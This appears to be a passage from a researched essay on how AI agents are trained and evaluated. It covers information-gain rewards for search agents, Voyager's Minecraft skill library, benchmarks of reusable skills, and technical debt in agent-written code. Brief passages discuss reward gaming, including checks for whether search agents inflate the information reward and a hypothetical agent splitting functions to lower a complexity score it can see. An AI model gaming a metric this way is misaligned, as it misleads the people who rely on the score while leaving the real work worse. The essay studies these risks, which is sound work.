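A trainer can also reward the model for each useful piece of information it finds, without changing the number of attempts. Researchers have tried this mostly on search agents, which answer a question by sending several queries to a search engine.

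A common way to train these agents is to sample a group of attempts at each question and reward each attempt according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, addressed this with a method called IGPO, which adds a reward after every search:

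reward = log P(correct answer, after the search) − log P(correct answer, before the search).

P is the probability that the model itself would give the correct answer, averaged on the log scale over the answer's tokens. If P starts at 0.02 and is 0.10, 0.08 and 0.60 after three successive searches, the rewards are 1.61, −0.22 and 2.01. They add up to log(0.60/0.02) = 3.40. A search that leaves P unchanged adds 0.

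These rewards have the same form as the shaping recipe from the first section, with log P as the potential and γ = 1. The recipe's guarantee doesn't hold here, because the potential at the end of an attempt depends on what the agent did, and because IGPO rescales the rewards within each group, which can make their total depend on the number of searches.

The trainer has to know the correct answer to calculate this reward, which limits training to questions that somebody has already answered. But the trainer needs to know less than the axe-maker's overseer did, because the trainer doesn't have to know which searches are good. The model doesn't need the answer after training.

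Wang, Dai and colleagues report that IGPO beat methods that reward only the final answer. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, rebuilt both kinds of method in the same software and got a different result. The table shows average accuracy on five question sets.

| Model | Format of search requests | Reward for final answer only | With information gain (IGPO) |
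|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | JSON | 49.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | XML-style | 42.4% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | JSON | 45.2% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | XML-style | 39.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | XML-style | 45.5% | 29.7% |

IGPO was better in one of five settings, by half a point. It uses the probabilities of the model it is training to measure what that model has learned from a search. Zhao and colleagues attribute its worst result to a weak base model, whose probabilities are a poor measure of this.

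The reward also changed how the agents searched. With Qwen3-8B and JSON requests, the IGPO agent made 3.0 searches per question, compared with 1.7 for the agent rewarded only for its answer. On a separate sample, 40% of what the IGPO agent retrieved repeated earlier results, compared with 4% for the other agent. When the final answer is wrong, the information reward dominates the training signal. Zhao and colleagues believe this pushes the agent to keep searching.

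Two of their other findings matter for training exploration. The standard copy of Wikipedia used in this research lacked documents needed for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions, so searching could not have found the evidence. Adding the documents raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points, more than the choice of training method did. Allowing 32 searches per question instead of 4 lowered accuracy by about 5 points for three of the four methods.

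Later work has extended the idea. *IG-Search* (2026) reports that the first search kept earning more reward than later ones throughout training, as expected if the reward measures new information. This is evidence that agents weren't gaming the reward, though it rules out only an agent that inflates every reward equally, not subtler tricks. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses information gain to decide which partly finished searches to continue during training.

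*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for a known answer. Its agents help users whose requests leave out necessary details, such as the departure airport for a flight. After the user replies, the trainer calculates the log-probability of the agent's next action twice, once with the actual reply and once with the reply replaced by "No information found". The difference is the agent's reward for having asked.

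This measures whether the reply influenced the agent, not whether it helped. A misleading reply that sends the agent to the wrong airport also earns a reward. Kong and colleagues therefore combine it with the reward for completing the task, and reduce its weight when the attempts in a group differ in how well they did. They report results 14% to 16% better than comparable methods that lack it, and found that the largest rewards went to steps relevant to the task.

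### Frontier models in unfamiliar games

Jiang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Krishnamurthy and colleagues in which language models didn't explore reliably without substantial help. ARC-AGI-3, a newer test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model in interactive games without explaining the rules or the goal, so it has to learn both by acting. People can solve all the games. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), frontier AI systems scored below 1% as of March 2026. Newer models have since done much better.

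A model's weights don't change during a game, so it has to keep whatever it learns by exploring in its context (the text it reads when choosing an action) or in notes it can load back into that context.

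## Voyager and skill libraries: tools that pay off in later tasks

Notes on a failed attempt help an agent retry the same task, while a tool can help with tasks that nobody has set yet. An optimizer that counts only the present task has no reason to make a tool for them. Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and build things from them, is a good place to study this because many of its tools are useful mainly for getting the next tool.

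### Paying for each link in the chain

To get a diamond, a player first collects logs, cuts them into planks, and makes sticks and a crafting table. The player can then make a wooden pickaxe, which digs stone but not iron. The player uses the stone to make a furnace and a stone pickaxe, which digs iron ore. The furnace turns the ore into ingots, which the player uses to make an iron pickaxe that can dig out a diamond.

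OpenAI's researchers estimated that a skilled Minecraft player needs more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to make a diamond tool. With a discount factor of 0.997, a reward 24,000 steps away is worth about 10⁻³¹ of its original value, so an agent rewarded only at the end has almost no incentive to cut down the first tree.

The MineRL competition, which began in 2019, gave agents points for each item on the way to a diamond. An agent earned 1 point for a log, 2 for planks, 4 each for sticks and a crafting table, 8 for a wooden pickaxe, 16 for stone, 32 each for a furnace and a stone pickaxe, 64 for iron ore, 128 for an iron ingot, 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for a diamond. Only the first item of each kind counted in each attempt. If every item had counted, an agent could have earned 9 points from each log by cutting it into four planks, and 114 logs would have been worth more than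 a diamond.

The competitors also had recordings of people playing, but no entry found a diamond in 2019. The best one averaged about 62 points, slightly less than the 67 points for reaching every milestone up to a stone pickaxe.

OpenAI's Video PreTraining project (2022) took a model trained to imitate players in about 70,000 hours of online video and trained it further with reinforcement learning, again with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The resulting model made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute attempts. A model that went through the same reinforcement learning without the videos earned almost no reward, so the item rewards worked only for an agent that already played somewhat like a person.

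DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues published in 2023, needed no human examples. It learns a model of the game and practices inside that model, looking 15 steps ahead and adding an estimate of the reward after that. It earned 1 point the first time it obtained each of twelve items, from the log to the diamond. With 100 million steps of training, or about 58 days of play, it found diamonds reliably, while the other algorithms in the comparison got no further than the iron pickaxe. The researchers made blocks break faster, because an agent that acts partly at random rarely holds a button down long enough to break them.

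In all three projects, the designers rewarded the agent for each step of the recipe, so it had to learn how to make a stone pickaxe but did not have to discover that one was worth making.

### How Voyager built its library

Voyager is a Minecraft agent that used GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest language model at the time, without any further training. Wang, Xie and colleagues described it in *Voyager* (2023). The designers did not write a list of rewards. They built a program that called GPT-4 repeatedly in a fixed cycle:

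1. The program describes the agent's possessions, surroundings and past tasks to GPT-4, which proposes a new task that is neither too easy nor out of reach. The researchers call this the automatic curriculum.
2. GPT-4 writes a short program to do the task, with some of the agent's earlier programs in front of it as building blocks.
3. The program runs in the game. Any error messages, along with reports of what happened, go back to GPT-4, which revises its code.
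4. A separate call to GPT-4 judges whether the agent has done the task and, if not, suggests what to change. After four unsuccessful rounds the agent moves on to another task.
5. If the task succeeded, the program goes into the skill library, filed under a description of what it does.

Voyager prompts a cheaper model, GPT-3.5, for general advice on the new task. It then searches the library for the programs whose descriptions are most similar to that advice combined with the latest feedback from the game. A program for making a stone pickaxe can thus call an earlier program for collecting wood, so later programs can do more without being longer.

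The researchers compared Voyager with three earlier language-model agents that they had adapted to Minecraft. In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager collected 3.3 times as many different items as the others and traveled 2.3 times as far. It made wooden tools up to 15.3 times faster, and it was the only one to make diamond tools, which it did in one run out of three. The exact ratios are unreliable because each method had only three runs, but the differences were large.

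The Voyager paper also reports tests with one component removed at a time. When tasks came in random order instead of from the curriculum, the number of items discovered fell by 93%. Without the check on whether a task had succeeded, the number fell by 73%. Without the library, Voyager kept up with the full system at first and then stopped making progress, as expected if saved programs matter mainly once there are many of them.

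A second experiment tested reuse by putting the agents in a new world with no items and giving them four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. Voyager needed about 19 rounds per task on average with its library, compared with about 30 rounds and one failure without it. The other agents solved none of the tasks within 50 rounds, but one of them, AutoGPT, solved some when given Voyager's library.

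Most of Voyager's foresight came from the curriculum. GPT-4 was trained on a lot of text about Minecraft, so it could propose making a furnace before the agent had any iron to smelt. The rest came from the designers, who told GPT-4 to write general programs that later ones could reuse. They also had the system save every program that passed its check, so GPT-4 did not choose which ones to keep.

### When a tool pays for itself

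Suppose a tool costs B to make and saves s each time someone uses it. After N uses it has saved N × s, so it pays for itself when

N > B / s.

The axe in the first section took three units of wood to make and gained two per step, so it made up for that wood on its second use. Voyager's library took 160 rounds to build and saved about 11 rounds per task in the new world. At that rate, after about 15 tasks it would have saved as many rounds as it took to build.

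Discounting makes a skill library harder to justify. If γ is applied per task, an endless series of later tasks has a combined weight of γ/(1 − γ), the same as the later plays of a slot machine. A planner would therefore build a library that needs 15 uses to make up for the work of building it only if γ were above about 0.94.

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai et al., 2023) applied this accounting to language models. GPT-4 used a few examples of each type of problem to write and test a Python function that solved it. GPT-3.5, a much cheaper model, then used the function on every new problem of that type, so GPT-4 was needed once per type instead of once per problem.

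OpenAI's list prices that spring were $0.03 per thousand input tokens for GPT-4 and $0.002 for GPT-3.5 (a token is a short piece of text). Suppose that GPT-4 uses 20,000 tokens to make a tool, that each problem takes 1,000 tokens with either model, and that every token costs the input price. Making the tool then costs $0.60. Solving a problem with GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 saves $0.03 − $0.002 = $0.028, so the tool pays for itself on the 22nd problem.

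| Problems | GPT-4 solves each one | GPT-4 makes a tool, GPT-3.5 uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.03 | $0.602 |
| 10 | $0.30 | $0.62 |
| 22 | $0.66 | $0.644 |
| 100 | $3.00 | $0.80 |

### Why an agent scored on one task builds nothing

Suppose an agent can solve a task with 50,000 tokens. With another 20,000, it can turn its solution into a general program, test the program on other inputs and write a description so that it can find the program again. Each later task of the same kind then takes 20,000 tokens instead of 50,000. Building the program uses more tokens in total if there is only one task (70,000 against 50,000), but fewer if there are two (90,000 against 100,000) or ten (250,000 against 500,000).

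If a trainer scores each task separately and subtracts a small penalty for every token, building a tool lowers the score by the penalty for 20,000 tokens each time, so training makes building rarer. This happens even if the agent keeps its library between tasks. The second task gets a better score, but the training method credits that score to the agent's actions during the second task, not to building the tool during the first.

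If a trainer scores only success or failure, the agent isn't penalized for the extra work of building a reusable tool, but it still gains nothing from that work. If the task has a time limit, the extra work can turn a success into a failure. The clearest example is writing a description of a program, because the program works equally well today without one. The agent also gains nothing from making code easy for other people to maintain.

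### Skills that people wrote

Coding agents in 2026 load saved procedures called skills. A skill is a folder that the agent opens when a task seems to call for it. It contains a file of instructions and sometimes scripts and reference documents. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) counted about two million public skills, including some duplicates across sources.

Li and colleagues tested whether skills help on 87 tasks in fields from natural science to office work, using automatic tests to mark each result as a pass or fail. Contributors supplied skills that contain general expertise for a type of problem but not the answer to the particular task. The researchers ran each task three times with the skills and three times without, using 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects a model to files and tools.

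The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7). On one task the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 94.4%. Short and medium-length instructions added about 20 points, but the most exhaustive documentation added 0.7.

The average probably overstates how much a typical skill helps, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference and supplied the right skills for each remaining task. Kang, Cho and Kim (2026), in *SkillRet*, cite another benchmark, for software engineering only, in which most public skills gave little or no improvement.

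Agents did worse with the skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues read the records and found that some skills prescribed an unnecessarily heavy procedure, some replaced a better approach the agent would have taken by itself, and some pointed it to software it couldn't debug. Some of the losses may be chance, since the largest was 7.4 percentage points, or four fewer passes in 54 runs.

*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review published in September, shows that chance can easily make a skill look harmful. If a skill has no effect and an agent passes each task half the time, the skill will appear to have hurt about 34% of tasks when each is run three times with it and three times without.

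A larger study from June, *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026), tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks covering about 500 published skills. A language model graded each result out of 100 for reaching the goal and for following the skill's instructions. Skills raised the overall score by 5.5 to 22.1 points, mostly by improving how well models followed the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 89.8 to 97.0 for reaching the goal and from 49.0 to 85.9 for following instructions.

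The researchers point out that such a gain is expected, since they derived the tasks and the grading criteria from the skills. An agent without the skill can't know, for example, which of two commands the skill's author prefers. They also told the agents that a relevant skill was available. All six researchers work at Tessl, the company that runs the skill registry they sampled. Their results are good evidence that a skill can make an agent work in a particular way, which is often what the skill's author wants, but weaker evidence that skills let agents do things they otherwise couldn't.

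### Skills that agents wrote

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills for each task and then solve the task using only those skills. All three did worse than with no skills.

| Agent | No skills | Its own skills | Skills from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

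The records showed three causes. Sometimes the agent never opened the skill it had written, sometimes writing the skill took effort away from solving the task, and sometimes the skill was wrong but written with confidence. The test was also as unfavorable to tool making as possible, because each skill served only one task. A skill that would have saved more effort than it took to write by its fifth use therefore counted as a loss.

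On an earlier version of the benchmark, agent-written skills neither helped nor hurt on average. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), the tasks and some of the skills have changed between versions, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested skill reuse on 100 variants of 20 tasks, made, for example, by changing the input data. A model wrote skills for a task after seeing its description and one variant. A separate agent, always running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used those skills on every variant of that task.

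That agent passed 10.2% of the variants with no skills and 74.5% with skills that people had written. With skills that models had written, it passed 27% to 31% on average, depending on the writing method. The best combination of model and method reached 38.8%, which closes about 45% of the gap between no skills and human-written ones. Agent-written skills did help here, but the researchers had chosen tasks that the agent usually failed without a skill and could solve with a human-written one. That choice lowers the pass rate without skills and raises the rate with human-written ones.

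The skills worked about as well on new variants as on the one the model had seen, so they had not become too specific to that example. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the skills lacked something every variant needed. Nearly all of these skills were plain instructions, whereas about a third of the human-written skills included scripts.

Generated skills could also make the agent worse. On tasks such as sorting files and running a simulation, it passed 16.7% without skills and between 4.2% and 15.3% with generated ones, depending on the method the model had used to write them. Getting the agent to open its skills was not enough to help. It used one method's skills 84% of the time, more than any other's, yet that method had the lowest average accuracy.

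Revision kept helping only when it brought in new information. In a longer experiment on office tasks, a model revised its skills over four rounds. When it had only its own review of its attempts to go on, accuracy rose after the first revision and then fell sharply. Accuracy kept rising through the fourth round when the model could question a teacher that had seen the human-written skills. The teacher gave directions without revealing those skills, but the method still depends on someone having written them, and a new task wouldn't come with them.

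### What a growing library costs

The break-even rule assumes that an agent finds and uses a tool whenever the tool would help, and that an unused tool costs nothing. Let q be the chance that the agent uses the tool on a task where it would help, and m the cost that storing it adds to each such task, through searching, reading and confusion. The tool then pays for itself when

N × (q × s − m) > B.

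In the earlier example, B is 20,000 tokens and s is 30,000. If q is 1 and m is 0, the program saves more tokens than building it used after one later task. If the agent uses the program in half of its tasks and the library adds 10,000 tokens to each task, the average net saving is 5,000 tokens per task, so this takes five later tasks. If the agent uses it in only 30% of tasks, the average net saving is negative, and the program never makes up for the tokens used to build it.

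Zhang describes a study of how library size affects performance. It covered 38 pairs of a task and a model in which every supplied skill had raised the pass rate by at least 4 points. When the researchers enlarged the library around those skills to 202 skills, the pooled pass rate fell by 21 points. They attribute about 14 of those points to agents choosing the wrong skills or none, and the rest is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Zhang calls this a conditional case study, not an estimate of what usually happens, because it began with skills known to help.

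Kang and colleagues studied how to search for skills, using 16,129 public skills and 4,392 requests. Existing search models often failed to rank the right skill near the top, and training them on such requests improved them considerably. On separate command-line tasks, agents given skills through this kind of search succeeded as often as before at 10% lower cost. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes testing agents with no skill, a hand-picked skill and a whole installed library, because most existing evidence covers only the first two.

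The cost of preparing the skills is also easy to leave out. Zhang argues that anyone making a claim about cost should state whether it includes preparation, and how many future uses that preparation is spread over. Someone who has to build a library for a short job can learn little from a comparison that starts with a finished one.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, counted the cost of preparing skills. They spent $5.40 on having language models shorten the skills for 40 SkillsBench tasks, hoping to make runs cheaper. On a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, a run with the original skill cost $0.0062 on average, and every shortened version cost slightly more. Shortening can save little because a skill is a small part of the text an agent processes, and the provider charges a reduced rate for text that repeats from one call to the next. Since the shorter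 skills saved nothing per run, reusing them would never recover the $5.40.

By their figures, one rewritten version did save money on a larger model, GPT-5.5, costing 3.47 cents per run instead of 4.06. Each rewrite had cost about 12 cents, so it would pay for itself after 21 runs. But the success rate fell from 64.2% to 55.8%, so each successful run cost almost the same, 6.2 cents instead of 6.3.

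The same study shows why people still write skills. The original skill raised the small model's success rate from 26.7% to 42.5%, with about the same token use as no skill. Suppose a person spends an hour writing the skill, values that hour at $50, and gains $5 from each success. The skill adds 0.158 successes per attempt, worth 79 cents, so it pays for itself after 64 attempts. It would not be worth writing for someone with only ten such tasks.

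### Rewarding a skill for its later results

To encourage useful tools, a trainer can base the reward for making a tool on results in later tasks. LaMer did something similar by crediting a model's reflection with the reward from its next attempt at the same task, but a skill library requires passing credit between different tasks.

Yu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLens*, apply the idea to the library and leave the model unchanged. They score a library S by

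J(S) = average over a set of tasks of [quality of the result − cost of using the library].

The system runs the agent on these tasks and collects reports on its failures. A language model then proposes edits that add, delete, update or merge skills. The system tests each edited library on the tasks and keeps the one with the highest J, or the old library if no edit beats it. A skill therefore stays only if the agent does better with it, and a skill that wastes tokens lowers J.

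On ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, Yu and colleagues report that the success rate rose from 45.0% to 51.3%. Part of that gain may come from another feature, which lets the agent accept some parts of a skill and rewrite or skip others.

The cost term in J covers finding, adapting and using skills on a task, but not the tokens used to try the edits, so J can favor a library whose benefits would never make up for the tokens used to prepare it. The set of tasks also has to resemble future tasks, and the system needs their correct answers. Yu and colleagues supply both the tasks and the answers, much as the designers of the Minecraft rewards supplied the recipe, although a set of solved tasks is easier to get than a list of the tools that will matter.

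Xu and Wu describe another system, SKILLER, which improves skills using the results of many runs. Its developers report that a small model with these skills can outperform a larger one with skills that people wrote. Xu and Wu found the opposite for skills rewritten once, with no feedback from runs. The difference fits the SkillLearnBench result that skills kept improving only while new information came in.

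In both systems, the process that edits the library accounts for later tasks. The agent that solves the tasks can keep its short horizon because it doesn't decide what to save.

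## Coding agents and the costs they leave to later changes

A hasty change to a program can make later tasks harder, unlike a saved skill, which makes them easier. Programmers call this technical debt, a term Ward Cunningham coined in 1992. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, define it as the burden that a change made to meet an immediate need can place on future work.

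Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a tool that searches files written in Python. The agent can write Python's rules directly into the search code, which is quick, or put them in a separate part so that it can add other languages later without changing the search. Both versions pass today's tests, and the difference matters only when the user asks for JavaScript, and then for Go. The separate part is like an option, because it takes extra work now and helps only if such requests come. If they never do, the quick version was the better choice.

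### Why the quick change wins

Suppose a quick change takes 10,000 tokens and a careful one takes 15,000, and each quick change adds 2,000 tokens to every later change. These are the total tokens used:

| Approach | 1 change | 6 changes | 10 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always quick | 10,000 | 90,000 | 190,000 |
| Always careful | 15,000 | 90,000 | 150,000 |

A quick change saves 5,000 tokens now but makes later changes take more, so it is worth making only if at most two more changes will follow. For ten changes, the best plan is to make the first seven carefully and the last three quickly, which takes 141,000 tokens. An agent that counts only the tokens used for the current change will make all ten quickly.

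Training gives a coding agent little reason to take extra care for the sake of later changes. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of how researchers train models to write code, reports that several prominent systems for fixing reported bugs base the reward mainly on whether the fix passes the tests. Such a reward gives no credit for that care or for building a reusable tool.

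### Agents that build on their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents have to extend programs they wrote themselves. The researchers wrote 36 programming problems with 196 stages in total. In the search tool problem, the first stage covers Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. At each stage, the agent gets the new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. The requirements describe only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose how to structure the code. It never sees the tests or its quality scores.

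Orlanski and colleagues measured quality in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the degree to which complexity piles up in a few overloaded functions (a function is a named block of code that does one job). It relies on cyclomatic complexity, or CC, which is roughly the number of branches in a function plus one. Each function has a mass,

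mass = CC × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of the total mass that sits in functions with a CC above 10.

For example, a program might have one function with a CC of 12 and 100 lines, for a mass of 120, and ten small functions with a mass of 15 each. Its erosion is 120/270, or 44%. If the agent adds the next feature to the large function, bringing it to a CC of 22 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 64%. If it writes three new functions instead, each with a CC of 4 and 16 lines, erosion falls to 38%.

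None of the 15 evaluated models passed all the tests at every stage of any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of stages. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Opus 4.7 let a program's main function grow from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It wrote nearly identical code for each of seven command options and never moved the shared part into its own function.

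The average cost per stage more than doubled from the first stage to the last, and the pass rate on the most basic tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. These results don't prove that bad structure caused the failures, because later stages may be harder, and even a well-built program is larger by then.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 Python projects written largely by people, and sampled up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each project's history.

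| Measure | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

People also leave technical debt, and erosion rose in about half of their projects. The difference in levels between human and agent code is still large, with only 18 of the 473 human projects more verbose than the average agent program. The difference in how fast the code degrades is harder to interpret, because an agent's step is a whole new feature in a young program, while a human step is the interval between two sampled commits, often in a mature project that people have had years to clean up.

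### The same task from two starting points

Pan and colleagues tested whether agent-written code makes the next change harder. They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects and had agents make the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. Since the task, agent and tests were the same, the difference in success measures how much harder the agent's earlier work made the later changes.

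Five coding systems, each tested with two models, produced 1,996 such pairs of attempts. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. The gap was 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third. At the first change, where both attempts started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, which indicates how much results vary by chance.

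The researchers then split the pairs by whether the agent's own starting code passed the tests from earlier changes. The table shows how often an agent completed the new task with all the earlier tests passing.

| Later tasks | Number | From the developers' code | From the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent's code already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
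| Agent's code passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

When the agent's earlier work passed its tests, it was as good a starting point as the developers' work. Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt consists mainly of failures that nobody repaired, rather than code that is harder to maintain. Agents that succeeded from both starting points also used about the same number of tokens in each case.

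This is good evidence about broken code but weaker evidence about bad structure. The typical developer change in these sequences was 17 lines long, in a project of about 1,700 lines, so one or two earlier changes by an agent could hardly damage the structure of the whole program. The comparison also favors the developers, because the researchers kept only sequences in which the developers' changes passed all the tests, which excluded human mistakes that made a test fail.

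One of their cases shows how structural debt can stay hidden. An agent had to make a scheduling program work with Python 3, a newer version of the language. The developer had defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent fixed only the places that used them at the time. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next. Later code from the project's history used the same names elsewhere, and 8 of 10 tests then failed in the agent's version.

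*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) makes a similar comparison using four agents on four benchmarks. Agents solved up to 13.1% fewer tasks when they built on agent code than on human code. Many of the usual measures of maintainability didn't explain the difference. The clearest signs were subtler, such as changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. Pan and colleagues also found that none of the six properties they measured, including complexity and the number of extra lines, predicted when an agent's earlier change would hurt the next one.

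These results conflict less than they seem to. Orlanski and colleagues show that agents' code gets worse by two structural measures, while the paired experiments test whether the next agent fails. Over a few small changes, worse structure doesn't seem to be the main reason for failure. Structure should matter most over dozens of large changes to a program that agents built from scratch, and nobody has yet run the paired experiment under those conditions.

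*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on larger changes. It grouped the histories of seven projects into 98 milestones, which change 27 files on average, and scored agents on adding new features without breaking existing ones. Frontier models scored over 80% when each milestone started from the correct code, but at most 38% when they had to build on their own work. The models kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate, while damage to existing features accumulated.

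### Two months of speed

These experiments leave out the people who use coding agents. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026, first released in November 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It dated each adoption by the first appearance of Cursor's settings files, then compared changes in these projects with changes in 1,380 similar projects without Cursor over the same months.

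In the first month, projects with Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. The gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% and code complexity rose by 41.6%, and both stayed up. The paper's discussion gives the rise in complexity as 25%, which doesn't match its results.

Much of this comes from having more code, because the researchers totaled complexity over each project. After they adjusted for size, projects with Cursor were still 9% more complex but had no more warnings than projects without it. The 9% is the better estimate of how much more complicated the code itself became.

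He and colleagues also estimated that a 41.6% rise in complexity would cut the lines added in the following month by about a fifth. It would take roughly a threefold increase to cancel the whole gain from Cursor, so complexity can't fully explain why the gain disappeared. The researchers suspect that many people tried Cursor, became frustrated and used it less. Projects that kept editing their Cursor settings kept some of the speed gain.

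The design can separate the effect of adopting Cursor from industry-wide trends, but not the agent's behavior from that of its users, who decided what to ask for and what to accept. The tools also date from 2024 and 2025, and current models are much stronger.

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), published in September, describes a planned study that does not involve users and has no results yet. Agents will redo past bug fixes and other changes from a collection of 450 open-source projects, and the study will compare their versions with the human ones on measures of maintainability. It will use only changes made before 2021, so that the human versions contain no code from modern agents.

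This can show whether agents make the same change in a messier way, but not whether the mess slows anyone down, because every agent starts from the developers' code. To estimate long-run effects, the researchers will add the measured differences to each project's recorded history. They acknowledge that this assumes the effects of separate changes simply add up, whereas a bad early decision may make every later change worse.

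### Horizon, skill, context or request

An agent could leave technical debt because its training rewarded only the present task, it lacks the skill to do better, it doesn't know what changes will come next, or its user asked only for the immediate change.

Lack of skill explains a lot of the broken code. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, no agent solved more than 53% of the first tasks, so many second tasks began from code that had never worked. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change on the previous task. A short horizon isn't needed to explain these failures, because even an agent that cared only about the current tests would try to pass them.

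Lack of skill is a weaker explanation for the messy code. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT 5.5 to avoid wasteful and overcomplicated code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, so the model could evidently write simpler code but didn't by default. The request also matters, since the standard prompt asked only for a solution and a list of the software it depends on.

Missing context is part of the cause. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Orlanski and colleagues let agents see the earlier conversation or the hidden tests, so an agent could break an old feature without finding out. Forgetting can't fully explain the poor results, though, because the agents in Deng and colleagues' experiment worked continuously on one project and still did badly. None of these agents knew what the next request would be. People often don't either, but a programmer who has worked on a product for years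 can guess better.

These studies don't test the role of the training horizon. All of them observed finished models, and the agents differ from the human programmers in many ways besides the horizon of their rewards. A direct test would train two copies of one model, rewarding one for the present task and the other for later tasks as well, and compare the code they write. An easier experiment would tell an agent at the start which features will come later. If its code became easier to extend, missing context would be part of the cause. If it didn't, that would suggest the cause is skill or training.

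The horizon explanation is still plausible because the reward doesn't distinguish between the two versions of the search tool. It explains why training wouldn't correct a messy habit but not where the habit came from. Models also learn from human code, some of which is messy.

### Asking for better code

The simplest remedy is to ask. Orlanski and colleagues tried an "anti-slop" prompt, which lists patterns to avoid, and a prompt that requires a written plan before any code. These are the results for the first:

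| Model | Prompt | Stages with all tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| GPT 5.4 | standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| GPT 5.4 | anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| GPT 5.5 | standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT 5.5 | anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |

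The code started out better but usually still got worse from stage to stage. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it started with. Planning first reduced erosion less than the anti-slop prompt did and lowered the pass rate more, by 3.6 points on average. The two prompts raised the cost per stage by about 12%.

The drop in correctness may be partly an artifact, because the standard results come from each model's best run. For GPT 5.5, the difference is 11 stages out of 196. Even if correctness didn't drop, the user would pay 12% more and the code would still decay.

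The agents couldn't see their scores, so they couldn't aim at them directly. An agent that could see them could easily cheat by splitting up complex functions. For example, cutting a function with a cyclomatic complexity of 19 in half at an arbitrary point gives two functions with a complexity of 10 each. If the original was the program's only function, erosion drops from 100% to zero, but the next programmer has to read two tangled functions instead of one.

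### Automatic checks

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) tests the effect of giving agents such a measurement while they work. It compares feedback on complexity, on test coverage, or on both against a simple reminder and no message. Feedback on complexity lowered erosion without reducing correctness, and the agents reworked most of the functions that the feedback named.

This is an easy way to get simpler code, and it avoids the loss of correctness that came with the prompts. But the agents received feedback on complexity, and the researchers then measured the concentration of complexity, so the result doesn't show whether the code's structure improved or only its score. The researchers expect the simpler code to lead to more correct programs later, but they write that current benchmarks can't demonstrate this.

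*From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) describes a related experiment, in which an agent can consult a commercial tool that locates structural problems in a file and gives the file an overall score called CodeHealth. The paper also limits its claims to how the feedback changes the agent's behavior, and makes no claims about how well the code holds up in real maintenance.

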